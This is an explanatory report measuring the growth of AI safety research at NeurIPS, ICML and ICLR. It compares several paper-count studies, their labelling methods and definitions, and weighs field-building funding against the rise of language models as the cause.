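# The growth of safety research at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR: what the paper counts show, and what caused it

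## The conferences, the campaign for safety research and the rise of language models

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A narrow definition covers work on getting highly capable systems to pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment), working out what goes on inside them (interpretability), and guarding against misuse and loss of control (security). A broad definition also includes general robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), uncertainty and explainability, and some researchers add fairness and privacy. Much of this work appears at three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish full lists of accepted papers. Several people have used those lists to measure how far safety research has grown, but they disagree about the amount of growth and its cause.

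### The three conferences and how a paper gets in

All three conferences deal with machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987. It includes talks, tutorials, demonstrations and workshops as well as refereed papers (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, met for the 43rd time in July 2026, in Seoul. In-person attendance was 20,456 on opening day (ICML, 2026), compared with 2,429 in 2017. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the youngest of the three.

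Each conference selects papers by peer review, and the procedure at NeurIPS is typical. Authors submit an anonymized paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, then review the ones they are assigned. The authors may answer criticisms but may not revise the paper at this stage. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, then joins the discussion and makes a first decision with a senior area chair. Once a paper is accepted, the authors restore their names and add a statement of who funded the work. According to the handbook of NeurIPS (2026), this statement should cover all third-party support over the previous 36 months. These statements and the affiliations printed under the title are the starting point for finding out who paid for safety research.

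ICLR is useful here because it also makes its rejected papers public, with the authors' names, at the end of the process. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if the authors ask for it.

Chance plays a large part in whether a conference accepts any one paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same sample of submissions. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality. Chance distorts totals by topic less because it affects papers on every topic, but those totals could still be skewed if reviewers as a group favor or disfavor safety papers.

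### Why acceptance counts as publication

Conference papers play a central role in computer science, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a step towards a journal article. *Beyond Journals* (2026) cites a German Research Foundation report which found that computer science is the only field where conference papers have this role. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, advises universities on judging candidates for promotion. Its current guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), ranks conference publication "on par with or preferred to journals". It gives acceptance rates below 20 percent as a mark of how competitive conference publication is, though NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR now accept about a quarter of the papers they receive.

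Computer scientists have long favored conferences over journals. Bouma-Sims (2021), in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, traced this preference through archives and interviews with eight professors. Conferences held the field together when it was small, and as computing expanded, their printed proceedings had room for papers that the journals could not fit in. In a survey for a 1994 National Research Council report, a substantial majority of faculty in experimental computing preferred conferences, mainly because results came out sooner.

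The chairs of ICLR, explaining their submission rules for 2027, wrote that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A young researcher can therefore build a career on a topic that reviewers regularly accept, which is the main reason for treating these lists as evidence about whether safety has become a normal part of the field.

### How fast the conferences grew

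*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 at five leading AI conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, and AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI in general. IJCAI did not meet in 2014, and excluding it, the rise would be somewhat less than tenfold.

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), has the best yearly figures for the three conferences alone. They cover the main track, each conference's principal reviewed program. The last column gives the total for all three.

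| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,898 | 1,084 | 687 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 2,334 | 1,183 | 859 | 4,376 |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 1,233 | 1,094 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 3,218 | 1,828 | 1,573 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4,034 | 2,610 | 2,260 | 8,904 |
| 2025 | 5,286 | 3,330 | 3,703 | 12,319 |

The total more than tripled in five years, and annual growth rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2025. The rise continued in 2026, when ICML accepted 6,552 papers and ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. Those two conferences together nearly matched the 2025 total for all three.

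Most of this growth comes from more submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The acceptance rate also rose, from about 20 percent to 24.5 percent, but that explains much less of the growth. At ICLR, submissions rose from 490 in 2017 to 11,672 in 2025, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* projects more than 60,000 for 2027. The ICLR chairs have responded by limiting each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in the area. Counts from 2027 on will reflect those limits as well as researchers' interests.

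Even the size of a conference depends on what one counts. NeurIPS has separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks and for position papers, each with its own chairs and criteria. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) gives about 4,500 accepted NeurIPS papers for 2024, while Silva gives 4,034, probably because the larger figure includes a side track. A new test for dangerous behavior in AI systems could easily go to the datasets track, where a main-track count would miss it. Main-track counts also exclude workshops, of which ICML alone held 44 in 2026.

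### Counts and shares

In a field growing this fast, almost every topic gains papers, so a rising count of safety papers does not by itself show that safety's share of the field is rising. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers one year, 20 of them on safety, and five years later accepts 3,400, 68 of them on safety. The number of safety papers has more than tripled, but their share of all accepted papers is still 2 percent. If the later year had only 50 safety papers, the count would still have more than doubled, while the share would have fallen to about 1.5 percent.

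The example uses the real growth rate. A topic at the three conferences needed about 3.4 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020 to keep the same share, which is why Silva reports shares. The count is still useful for estimating how much safety research exists or how many people could review it, but the share shows whether safety grew faster than machine learning as a whole.

### How researchers decide what is a safety paper

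Studies of this kind, which treat publications as data, are called bibliometric. Researchers collect the records of every paper at chosen conferences over several years, label each paper by topic, and count the papers on each topic by year. Some also record the authors' employers, the funders they thank, or how often later papers cite the work. Collecting the records is fairly easy, but labeling takes judgment because papers don't come already classified as safety research. A "safety paper" in any of these counts is therefore one that the study classified that way. Researchers label papers in three ways.

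Keyword searches are the easiest way to count safety papers. A program looks for a list of terms in titles and abstracts, and anyone can repeat the search and get the same result. But words can have more than one meaning. As Silva points out, "alignment" may refer to matching up two images or to giving an AI system the right values, and "bias" may be statistical or social. Vocabulary also changes. If researchers in 2016 worked on a problem under a different name, a list drawn up in 2026 will miss their papers, and growth will look steeper than it was.

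Another method counts the papers whose authors chose safety as the subject area when they submitted. Authors choose from the conference's list, which also includes areas such as probabilistic methods. The count shows how authors want others to see their work, without an outsider's interpretation. But it can't separate topics more finely than the list does, and organizers sometimes revise the list. When they add a category, a topic can seem to appear suddenly even though authors had been submitting the same work under other categories for years.

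The newest method is to give a language model each paper's title and abstract, together with written definitions. Silva used it on 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. This first pass kept doubtful cases. A second pass, with longer instructions, judged how central the safety or ethics concern was and dropped papers where it was minor, leaving 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates.

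Silva tested the labels by running a second model from a different company on a sample. The two models' chance-corrected agreement on which papers to keep in the first pass was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. On the second pass it was only 0.46, partly because most papers passed, which makes agreement by chance more likely. One of the two authors then examined the disagreements and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. This supports the labels, but the check could not catch papers that both models mislabeled in the same way. The definition of safety research affects the count even more than labeling errors do. Silva chose a narrow definition and put general robustness work in another class, and a broader definition would give a larger count from the same papers and the same model.

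### Two proposed causes

Field-building is spending and organizing meant to bring more researchers into safety. Its supporters, mostly philanthropic funders and nonprofit groups, worried that universities and companies would otherwise neglect the risks from very capable AI. Grants to academic groups began around 2015, fellowships for doctoral students around 2018, and introductory courses and mentored research programs around 2021. Organizers have also offered prizes for papers and benchmarks, and run workshops at the big conferences, where students can show early work and meet others in the area. Silva, a critic of the field, describes a community with shared methods and overlapping funding networks that developed mainly outside universities. Supporters can agree with that description, but it is harder to establish whether the money produced papers that nobody would otherwise have written.

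The language-model surge is the rapid growth of research on large language models, systems that learn to predict what comes next from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and follow instructions. It took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On this account, safety research grew because anyone could now type questions into a capable model, so a graduate student could run experiments on misuse or deception, which until then had been largely theoretical topics.

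*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) finds that AI publications grew almost exponentially over the past decade, especially in 2023 and 2024, and calls language models the likely driver in those two years. That is an inference from dates, and publications were already rising steeply before ChatGPT. Researchers submitted papers for ICLR 2023 in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so none of those submissions could have been a response to it. The surge here means research about language models, not papers written with their help. AI writing tools can increase the number of papers on every topic, but they would raise safety's share only if safety researchers used them more than others, or to greater effect.

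Field-builders have paid for a good deal of research on language models, and both their programs and the models expanded in the early 2020s, so either could explain a rise in the number of safety papers. The first question is whether safety's share of the field changed at all and, if so, when safety became a recognized area at these conferences. The second is whether field-builders brought researchers in, or whether language models would have drawn them to the same problems anyway.

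## The view that safety became a recognized area in 2023 and 2024

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from July 2026, and Silva's count from November 2026 support the view that safety went from a marginal area of machine learning to an established one within about two years. In both counts, safety's share of accepted papers nearly tripled between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. Both use a narrow definition of safety that excludes most work on general reliability, explainability or fairness.

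### How the Tracker counted

The Tracker covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 through 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 through 2025. Its makers wanted an overview of safety research that would help people set priorities. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, supported the project with a grant.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers work on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment. A second class covers truthfulness, reliability and explainability, a third covers ethics and fairness, and the fourth, general capabilities, covers everything else. Because each paper gets only one class, explainability research that a broad definition of safety would include isn't counted as safety if the model puts it in the second class.

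The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics, such as interpretability or scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). It also rated how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale, but the total includes every safety paper regardless of its rating. A separate search of the full texts looked for safety organizations and funders, to provide evidence about what caused the growth.

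The makers revised the model's instructions until its choices matched their own criteria. They published the instructions, the code and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can check individual labels for mistakes. The July results did not include an error rate, so they don't show how common mistakes are.

| Conference year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
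|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

By this definition, the three conferences together accepted fewer than 50 safety papers a year before 2023. In 2026, about one in twelve papers at ICLR and ICML was on safety. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, an overview for the cloud company Nebius, put papers on AI agents at about 4 percent of the same two conferences. Safety's share seems to be about twice that of agents, one of the most fashionable topics in the field, though Sokolov and Kogan used a different method and left out benchmark papers.

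The 2026 row lacks NeurIPS because NeurIPS announced its decisions to authors on 24 September, after the Tracker came out. Sokolov and Kogan count 7,896 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2026, more than at either of the other conferences. If safety had the same share there as at the other two, NeurIPS would add about 660 safety papers and bring the year's total to roughly 1,660.

Safety's share at NeurIPS may differ, since topics can shift within a year. Sokolov and Kogan found that the share of papers on coding agents more than doubled between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December. But safety's share at NeurIPS would have to be below about 2.6 percent for the 2026 figure to fall below the 2025 level. A drop that large is unlikely, since safety's share was similar at all three conferences in the Tracker's data.

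### Silva's count at ten conferences

Silva's count starts a year later and ends in 2025, but it also covers AAAI, three conferences on natural language processing and three on ethics and society. Of its 69,290 papers, 76.5 percent come from machine learning conferences, 21.1 percent from language conferences and 2.5 percent from ethics conferences. Silva excluded another 54 papers because they had no usable abstract.

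Silva thinks a narrow definition of safety fails to protect people from the harms AI already does, but used one because AI companies rely on it when they decide which dangers require action. Some borderline cases needed rules:

- Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the model is a toy.
- Social bias in language models goes to ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.
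- Attacks that extract private data from a language model count as safety, while methods for protecting privacy during training count as ethics.
- Resistance to hostile inputs counts as safety for language models and agents, but as reliability for narrow image-recognition systems.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the lenient first pass, and a later version of the same model made the stricter second one. The second pass gave each candidate paper one point if safety was a side note, two if it was one of several equal goals, and three if it was the main goal. Only papers with two or three points stayed in the study. The second pass could only lower the count of safety papers, because it could not add any. Silva tested the labels with a second model and a human reader, and also compared them with labels from an earlier study. The two studies' labels matched much more closely on ethics than on safety.

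| Conference year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 126 | 16,935 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

The figure for 2021 and 2022 is what remains of the six-year total of 2,182 after subtracting the other years.

In 2025 safety overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. That lead is too small to mean much, especially since judging how central safety is to a paper was the least reliable part of the labeling. The lead is much clearer at the seven machine learning and language conferences, where Silva found 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Over all six years, ethics had almost twice as many papers as safety.

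The ethics figures are also a check on the jump in safety papers. The same model classified abstracts from the same conferences, and ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of papers throughout. If the model had just been more likely to label recent abstracts as having a social purpose, ethics would probably have risen steeply too.

The second pass makes the rise look much steeper. According to Silva, the final share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-pass share in every year. The second pass therefore removed a modest part of the candidates in 2025 but must have removed most of them in 2020. Adding 1.5 points back to each year gives first-pass shares of about 2 percent in 2020, 3 percent in 2023, 5.5 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. On those figures, the share grew about fourfold in five years instead of thirteenfold, and rose by a little over 80 percent between 2023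 and 2024 instead of nearly tripling.

Silva argues that the trend is not an artifact of the lenient first pass, because the two lines run parallel. They do rise by similar numbers of percentage points, but not by the same multiple. Silva also concludes that safety papers focused more on safety over time, with fewer mentioning it only in passing. But many of the 2020 candidates may never have been safety papers under a narrow definition, since the first pass deliberately kept doubtful cases. The Tracker's count supports the low starting point, since it found only 0.7 percent in 2020 even without a second pass.

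### Taking out the growth of the conferences

Growth in the number of safety papers equals growth in the size of the conferences multiplied by growth in safety's share. For the Tracker's whole period, 2019 to 2026, the split is:

999 ÷ 9 = (11,979 ÷ 2,701) × (8.34% ÷ 0.333%)

111 ≈ 4.4 × 25

The 111-fold rise in safety papers is the product of a 4.4-fold rise in conference size and a 25-fold rise in safety's share of accepted papers. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Counting a full year of NeurIPS would raise the growth in conference size to about 7.4-fold.

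The figure of 25 is shaky, however, because it starts from nine papers. If the model missed another nine in 2019, the rise in share would be half as large. The comparison between 2023 and 2024 starts from 101 papers, so a few errors matter much less:

370 ÷ 101 = (8,905 ÷ 6,619) × (4.15% ÷ 1.53%)

3.7 ≈ 1.35 × 2.7

The three conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024, 269 more than in 2023. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, they would have accepted about 136. The growth of the conferences therefore accounts for about 35 of the additional papers, and the rise in safety's share accounts for about 234.

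Silva's figures give almost the same result for that year.

| Count and period | Growth in safety papers | Growth in all papers | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 2019 to 2026 | 111-fold | 4.4-fold | 25-fold |
| Tracker, 2020 to 2025 | 29-fold | 3.3-fold | 8.6-fold |
| Silva, 2020 to 2025 | 38-fold | 2.9-fold | 13-fold |
| Tracker, 2023 to 2024 | 3.7-fold | 1.35-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Silva, 2023 to 2024 | 3.6-fold | 1.35-fold | 2.7-fold |

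The two counts give similar safety shares for 2025, at 6.1 and 6.4 percent, but different growth since 2020, at 8.6-fold and 13-fold. Most of the difference comes from the 2020 shares, 0.7 and 0.5 percent, which are so small that a gap of 0.2 points changes the multiple a lot. Multiples from 2019 or 2020 are therefore a poor guide to how much safety grew. The shares themselves, or the change from 2023, are better.

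A higher share of accepted papers could mean that researchers submitted more safety work or that reviewers became more willing to accept it. The Tracker's makers note that general acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 percent. If safety had made up the same share of submissions in 2023 and 2024, reviewers would have had to accept safety papers 2.7 times as often in 2024, going from, say, 25 percent to 68 percent. That is hard to believe, so most of the rise must have come from more researchers submitting safety papers. ICLR makes its rejected papers public, which would allow a direct test, but both counts cover only accepted papers.

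### A jump or a longer climb

The Tracker's yearly shares show two patterns, depending on how one measures change. Measured in percentage points, the share began a steeper climb in 2024 that has not yet leveled off. Before 2024, it never rose by more than 0.6 points in a year. It then rose by 2.6 points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026.

In relative terms, safety's share of papers grew by 172 percent between 2023 and 2024, compared with an average of about 46 percent a year from 2019 to 2023 and about 42 percent a year from 2024 to 2026. On this reading, safety was already growing quickly from a tiny base, had one exceptional year, and then returned to roughly its old pace. The early average is uncertain because there were only nine safety papers in 2019. Measured from 2020, it is about 29 percent a year, which makes 2024 look even more unusual.

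Both patterns support the view that something changed around 2023 and 2024. But only the relative figures suggest that researchers had already been building up the area for years, while it was still too small for most people to notice.

A small topic doubling its share in a year is not unusual. Sokolov and Kogan found that the number of papers on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, rose from 6 to 22 between ICLR and NeurIPS in 2026. Over the same months, the share of papers on chain-of-thought (getting a model to reason in writing before it answers) fell by about 40 percent. Safety's rise looks more like recognition than fashion because its share kept growing for two more years, and from a base of hundreds of papers.

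The conference year also lags the research. For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS took papers until 6 May and announced decisions more than four months later. ICLR papers are due in the autumn before the conference. If the calendar was similar two years earlier, the 2024 counts cover research finished between about the autumn of 2023 and the spring of 2024. The turn towards safety would then have begun in 2023, although it hardly shows in that year's totals. This timing fits other accounts, cited by Silva, that place the rise of safety as an institution in 2023.

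### How far the two counts confirm each other

Two studies find a 2.7-fold rise in the same year, but they overlap too much for this to be strong confirmation. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supply 59 percent of Silva's papers, so most of the evidence is the same. Both studies also used DeepSeek models to process titles and abstracts, and successive versions of a model may well make the same mistakes. Silva's check with another company's model reduces this risk somewhat.

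The categories are nearly the same too. The Tracker describes its safety class as "frontier & misalignment", and Silva names the class "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment". Both group truthfulness, reliability and explainability together. Silva's 19 safety topics include all 17 of the Tracker's and add only harm evaluations and third-party auditing. Two teams working separately would be unlikely to produce such similar lists.

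Silva does not cite the Tracker, and credits the topics to published research agendas, including one from Anthropic. What the two teams have published fits two explanations: Silva could have drawn on the Tracker's instructions, which had been public since July, or both teams could have started from some earlier list. In either case, Silva did not test the Tracker's idea of what safety is.

The totals of accepted papers are less revealing. The two studies' totals for the three conferences combined are the same in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024. Anyone who copied the official lists carefully would get those numbers. In 2021 the totals differ by 298, so the teams probably collected at least some of their data separately.

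The Tracker's makers want safety research to do well, while Silva argues that it neglects racism and harm to Black people. Rapid growth suits both sides, since a field that has come to dominate AI is a more important target for Silva's criticism. Their different sympathies would be reassuring if one side had hoped to find little growth.

Silva's study does add evidence from more conferences. Two-fifths of the papers in its set come from outside the three conferences that the Tracker covers, and the jump still appears after a second pass that removed nearly a third of the candidates. This makes it unlikely that the rise came from a quirk of one conference or from papers that mention safety only in passing.

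The two studies could have reached similar totals by counting different papers. They seem to differ about the early years. The Tracker's largest topic in 2020 through 2022 was resistance to hostile inputs, while more than half of Silva's safety papers in 2020 were about understanding how models work. The additional conferences may explain part of this difference, but the two models may also have classified papers differently and produced similar totals by chance. Comparing the labels paper by paper would show whether that happened. The Tracker's labels are already public, and Silva plans to release the other set.

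Both studies also depend on how authors describe their work, since the models were given only titles and abstracts. An author who wrote about "robustness" in 2020 might present much the same research as "safety" in 2024. That is only partly a problem for this view, because authors who expect the word "safety" to help with reviewers are treating it as a recognized area. Such relabeling would still mean that the research had changed less than the counts suggest.

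Silva's rule on hostile inputs could have a similar effect. If a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024, only the 2024 work would count as safety research, even though the subject had changed fairly little. How much such cases contributed to the jump depends on how much related work the conferences published before 2023, and on whether that work should count as safety research.

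## The view that safety was already there and its share has barely moved

Long before 2023, the conferences published many papers that tested whether AI systems cope with noisy data, looked for ways to explain their decisions, or defended them against people who try to fool them. If safety is defined broadly enough to include this work, safety research has grown at roughly the same pace as AI research in general. People who hold this view conclude that most of the concern is old, and that the change around 2023 was in the wording and the mix of topics.

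Their evidence comes from two running counts, at Stanford and Georgetown universities, and two literature reviews. Only one of the reviews argues for continuity. The other three projects chose a broad definition for their own purposes, so there is little reason to suspect them of skewing the figures to support this view.

### Stanford's count at six conferences

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts papers on making AI systems safe, fair and reliable. It covers NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The six conferences accepted 329 such papers in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025.

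These papers made up about 8 percent of the total at each of the four general conferences in 2025. HAI reports that this share has been flat since 2019 except at AAAI, where it fell from around 13 percent in 2024.

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) explains how the team found the papers. They collected papers from the conferences' websites and searched them for keywords. People then checked the papers found through the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest from their titles and abstracts. The keywords fall into four groups:

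| Subtopic | Some of the keywords | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | safety, security, attacks, adversarial learning, red teaming, fraud detection | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | discrimination, bias mitigation, group fairness, justice | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | interpretability, explainable AI, causality, auditing | 393 | 355 | 405 |
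| Privacy and data governance | differential privacy, machine unlearning, confidentiality | 213 | 186 | 248 |

The columns add up to more than the yearly totals because one paper can belong to several subtopics. The keyword list is broad enough that a paper on detecting fraud could qualify, yet it omits both "alignment" and "robustness".

HAI gives exact shares only for 2025, so the shares from 2020 on are calculated by dividing its counts by Silva's totals for the same six conferences. Applying HAI's 2025 percentages to Silva's totals gives about 1,480 papers, close to the 1,521 that HAI reports, so the two sources are consistent.

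| Conference year | Responsible-AI papers | Share of all accepted papers | Security and safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

The overall shares are higher than 8 percent partly because they include the two ethics conferences, where more than half of the papers qualified in 2025.

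Between 2020 and 2025, the number of responsible-AI papers grew 3.1-fold while the conferences grew 2.9-fold, so nearly all of the increase came from the conferences getting bigger. Their share of all papers rose until 2023, then lost most of that gain over the next two years, when safety is said to have broken through. In Silva's narrow count, the share rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent over the same five years.

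The share of papers on security and safety barely changed between 2022 and 2024, going from 4.3 to 4.4 percent, and it slipped again in 2025. The number of these papers nearly doubled in 2024, from 276 to 521, the same year the narrow counts jumped. But the conferences also grew by 37 percent that year, and 2023 had been a weak year for the subtopic.

Fairness papers rose by a similar proportion in 2024, from 212 to 408, so safety's growth that year was not unusual either. In 2025, privacy grew by 33 percent and security and safety by 23 percent, although HAI calls security and safety the fastest-growing subtopic.

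### How far to trust the flat line

A fixed list of keywords can understate growth if researchers start using words that are not on it. HAI's count shows signs of this. In 2020, HAI's keywords found 168 papers on security and safety, about five times as many as the 34 in Silva's narrow count. In 2025 they found 641, half of Silva's 1,282. Silva covers more conferences and counts much interpretability work as safety, while HAI puts it under transparency. Even so, HAI's broader count went from far above Silva's to far below it, so it probably missed some of the newer work.

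The series may also combine more than one method. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), matches the series' totals for both 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the team kept its old figures and added a new year. If the team also tightened its checks, the 2025 count would be low compared with the others. The figures for the United States and China almost swapped between 2024 and 2025, which is hard to explain by a real shift in who does the research and may point to a change in the checks.

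These problems affect the last year or two most. They cast less doubt on the claim that the conferences were already accepting a substantial amount of broadly defined safety work in 2019 and 2020. A list without "robustness" probably missed some of that work.

### Georgetown's count of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles that extends far beyond the main conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output rose by 312 percent over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of all AI research.

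ETO defines safety research as work that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, while causing as little unintended harm as possible. Safety must be the main subject of the article. The definition includes:

- resistance to hostile inputs, noisy data and conditions that differ from those in training
- explainability
- unwanted bias
- alignment with human values and intentions
- monitoring, control and testing of systems in use

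It leaves out most work on privacy, general improvements in accuracy, and philosophical arguments about what fairness should mean. Public policy papers are also less likely to qualify.

Designers rarely write down everything they want a system not to do, so ETO makes reasonable assumptions about what they intend. For example, it assumes that the makers of a self-driving car do not intend it to kill people, and that the makers of a credit-scoring system do not intend it to discriminate illegally. Research on preventing either outcome can therefore count as safety research.

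The database held too many articles to read, so ETO trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles into those that fit the definition and those that don't. Staff first labeled a set of articles by hand, refining the definition over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple rules for guessing the label, most of them probably based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time. It used these rules to label a training set and trained the classifier on those labels. ETO tested the classifier on a separate set before running it on all the English-language AI articles in the database.

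Unlike a plain keyword search, this method can recognize a safety article that lacks the obvious words. But the classifier learned from rules that were often wrong, and ETO warns that it sometimes flags articles on other subjects. The rules also used clues such as the year of publication. If a rule treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, it would have built some growth into the labels. The 312 percent figure would then be too high, and the case for continuity would be stronger.

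ETO's earlier release, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315 percent over that period and again a share of 2 percent. Almost all of this growth came before ChatGPT's release, which is good evidence that the broad field was growing quickly before the language-model surge. The growth was not perfectly steady, since ETO also found an especially big jump in 2023.

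The unchanged 2 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two releases share five of their six years and each gives one rounded figure for the whole period. Safety's share stayed level from 2018 to 2023 only if AI research as a whole quadrupled, as safety research did. If AI research only doubled, safety's share could have risen from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, and the figure for the period would still round to 2.

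ETO's count also covers too many papers to reveal much about change at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If 45,000 articles are 2 percent of the total, researchers published roughly two million AI articles in those six years. The three conferences accepted about 20,000 papers from 2020 through 2023. Safety research could have become a large share of those papers without changing ETO's percentage much.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports newer data, covering 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University and 588 from Tsinghua University. Both are leading centers of AI research generally, which fits the idea that safety, broadly defined, is an ordinary part of the field. The new data include the first year of the jump in the narrow counts, but a six-year total would still mostly reflect earlier years.

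### Growth that began in 2015 or 2016

Two reviews place the start of rapid growth well before 2023. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 through 2019. They divided safety into technical work, ethics and policy, and wrote separate searches for topics such as explainability, fairness, value alignment and safe exploration (how a system can learn by trial and error without causing harm). They adjusted the searches on Scopus until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant, then ran them on the other two databases.

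Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in safety research since 2015. Interpretability and explainability contributed most to it, and work on resistance to hostile inputs also grew strongly. Ethics research grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010, while policy papers were rare until 2018.

Much of what they found would not fit a narrow count. Among journals, *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical papers, with 249. Over 1,000 papers listed decision trees as a keyword and 929 listed fuzzy systems, both older techniques that are easier for people to follow than neural networks. These papers show that researchers were worrying about opaque systems long before chatbots. Whether they belong to the history of AI safety depends on the definition of safety.

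The 90 percent test shows that most of the results were relevant, but not how many relevant papers the searches missed. This matters for dating the growth, because earlier work under other names would be missing. The search for work on hostile inputs used only the phrase "adversarial examples", and the general search used only "AI safety" and "safe AI". Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may be too high or too low, and that the number of places to publish had also grown.

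Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, relied more on reading. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. The search found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works (snowball sampling), because database searches can miss important work that has not been peer reviewed.

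They then read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one very specific use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

The number of publications in this smaller set grew increasingly fast from 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the spread of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, partly caused this. Their selection may exaggerate the growth, because early robustness researchers had less reason to give safety as a motive, and papers that did not do so would have been excluded.

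Neither review gives safety's share of all AI research, and both end before the jump in the narrow counts. They support the claim that safety research was already there and growing, but they can't show that its share stayed the same.

### Old problems in new words

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the fullest argument for continuity. Engineers developed safety practices for aircraft, medicines and the internet as each technology spread, and they see AI safety as the next step in that tradition. The largest group of papers in their review dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors or unusual cases in the data. They compare this work with reliability engineering, which is meant to make machines work in varied conditions. Safe exploration resembles control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within set limits, and attacks on AI systems resemble older problems in cybersecurity.

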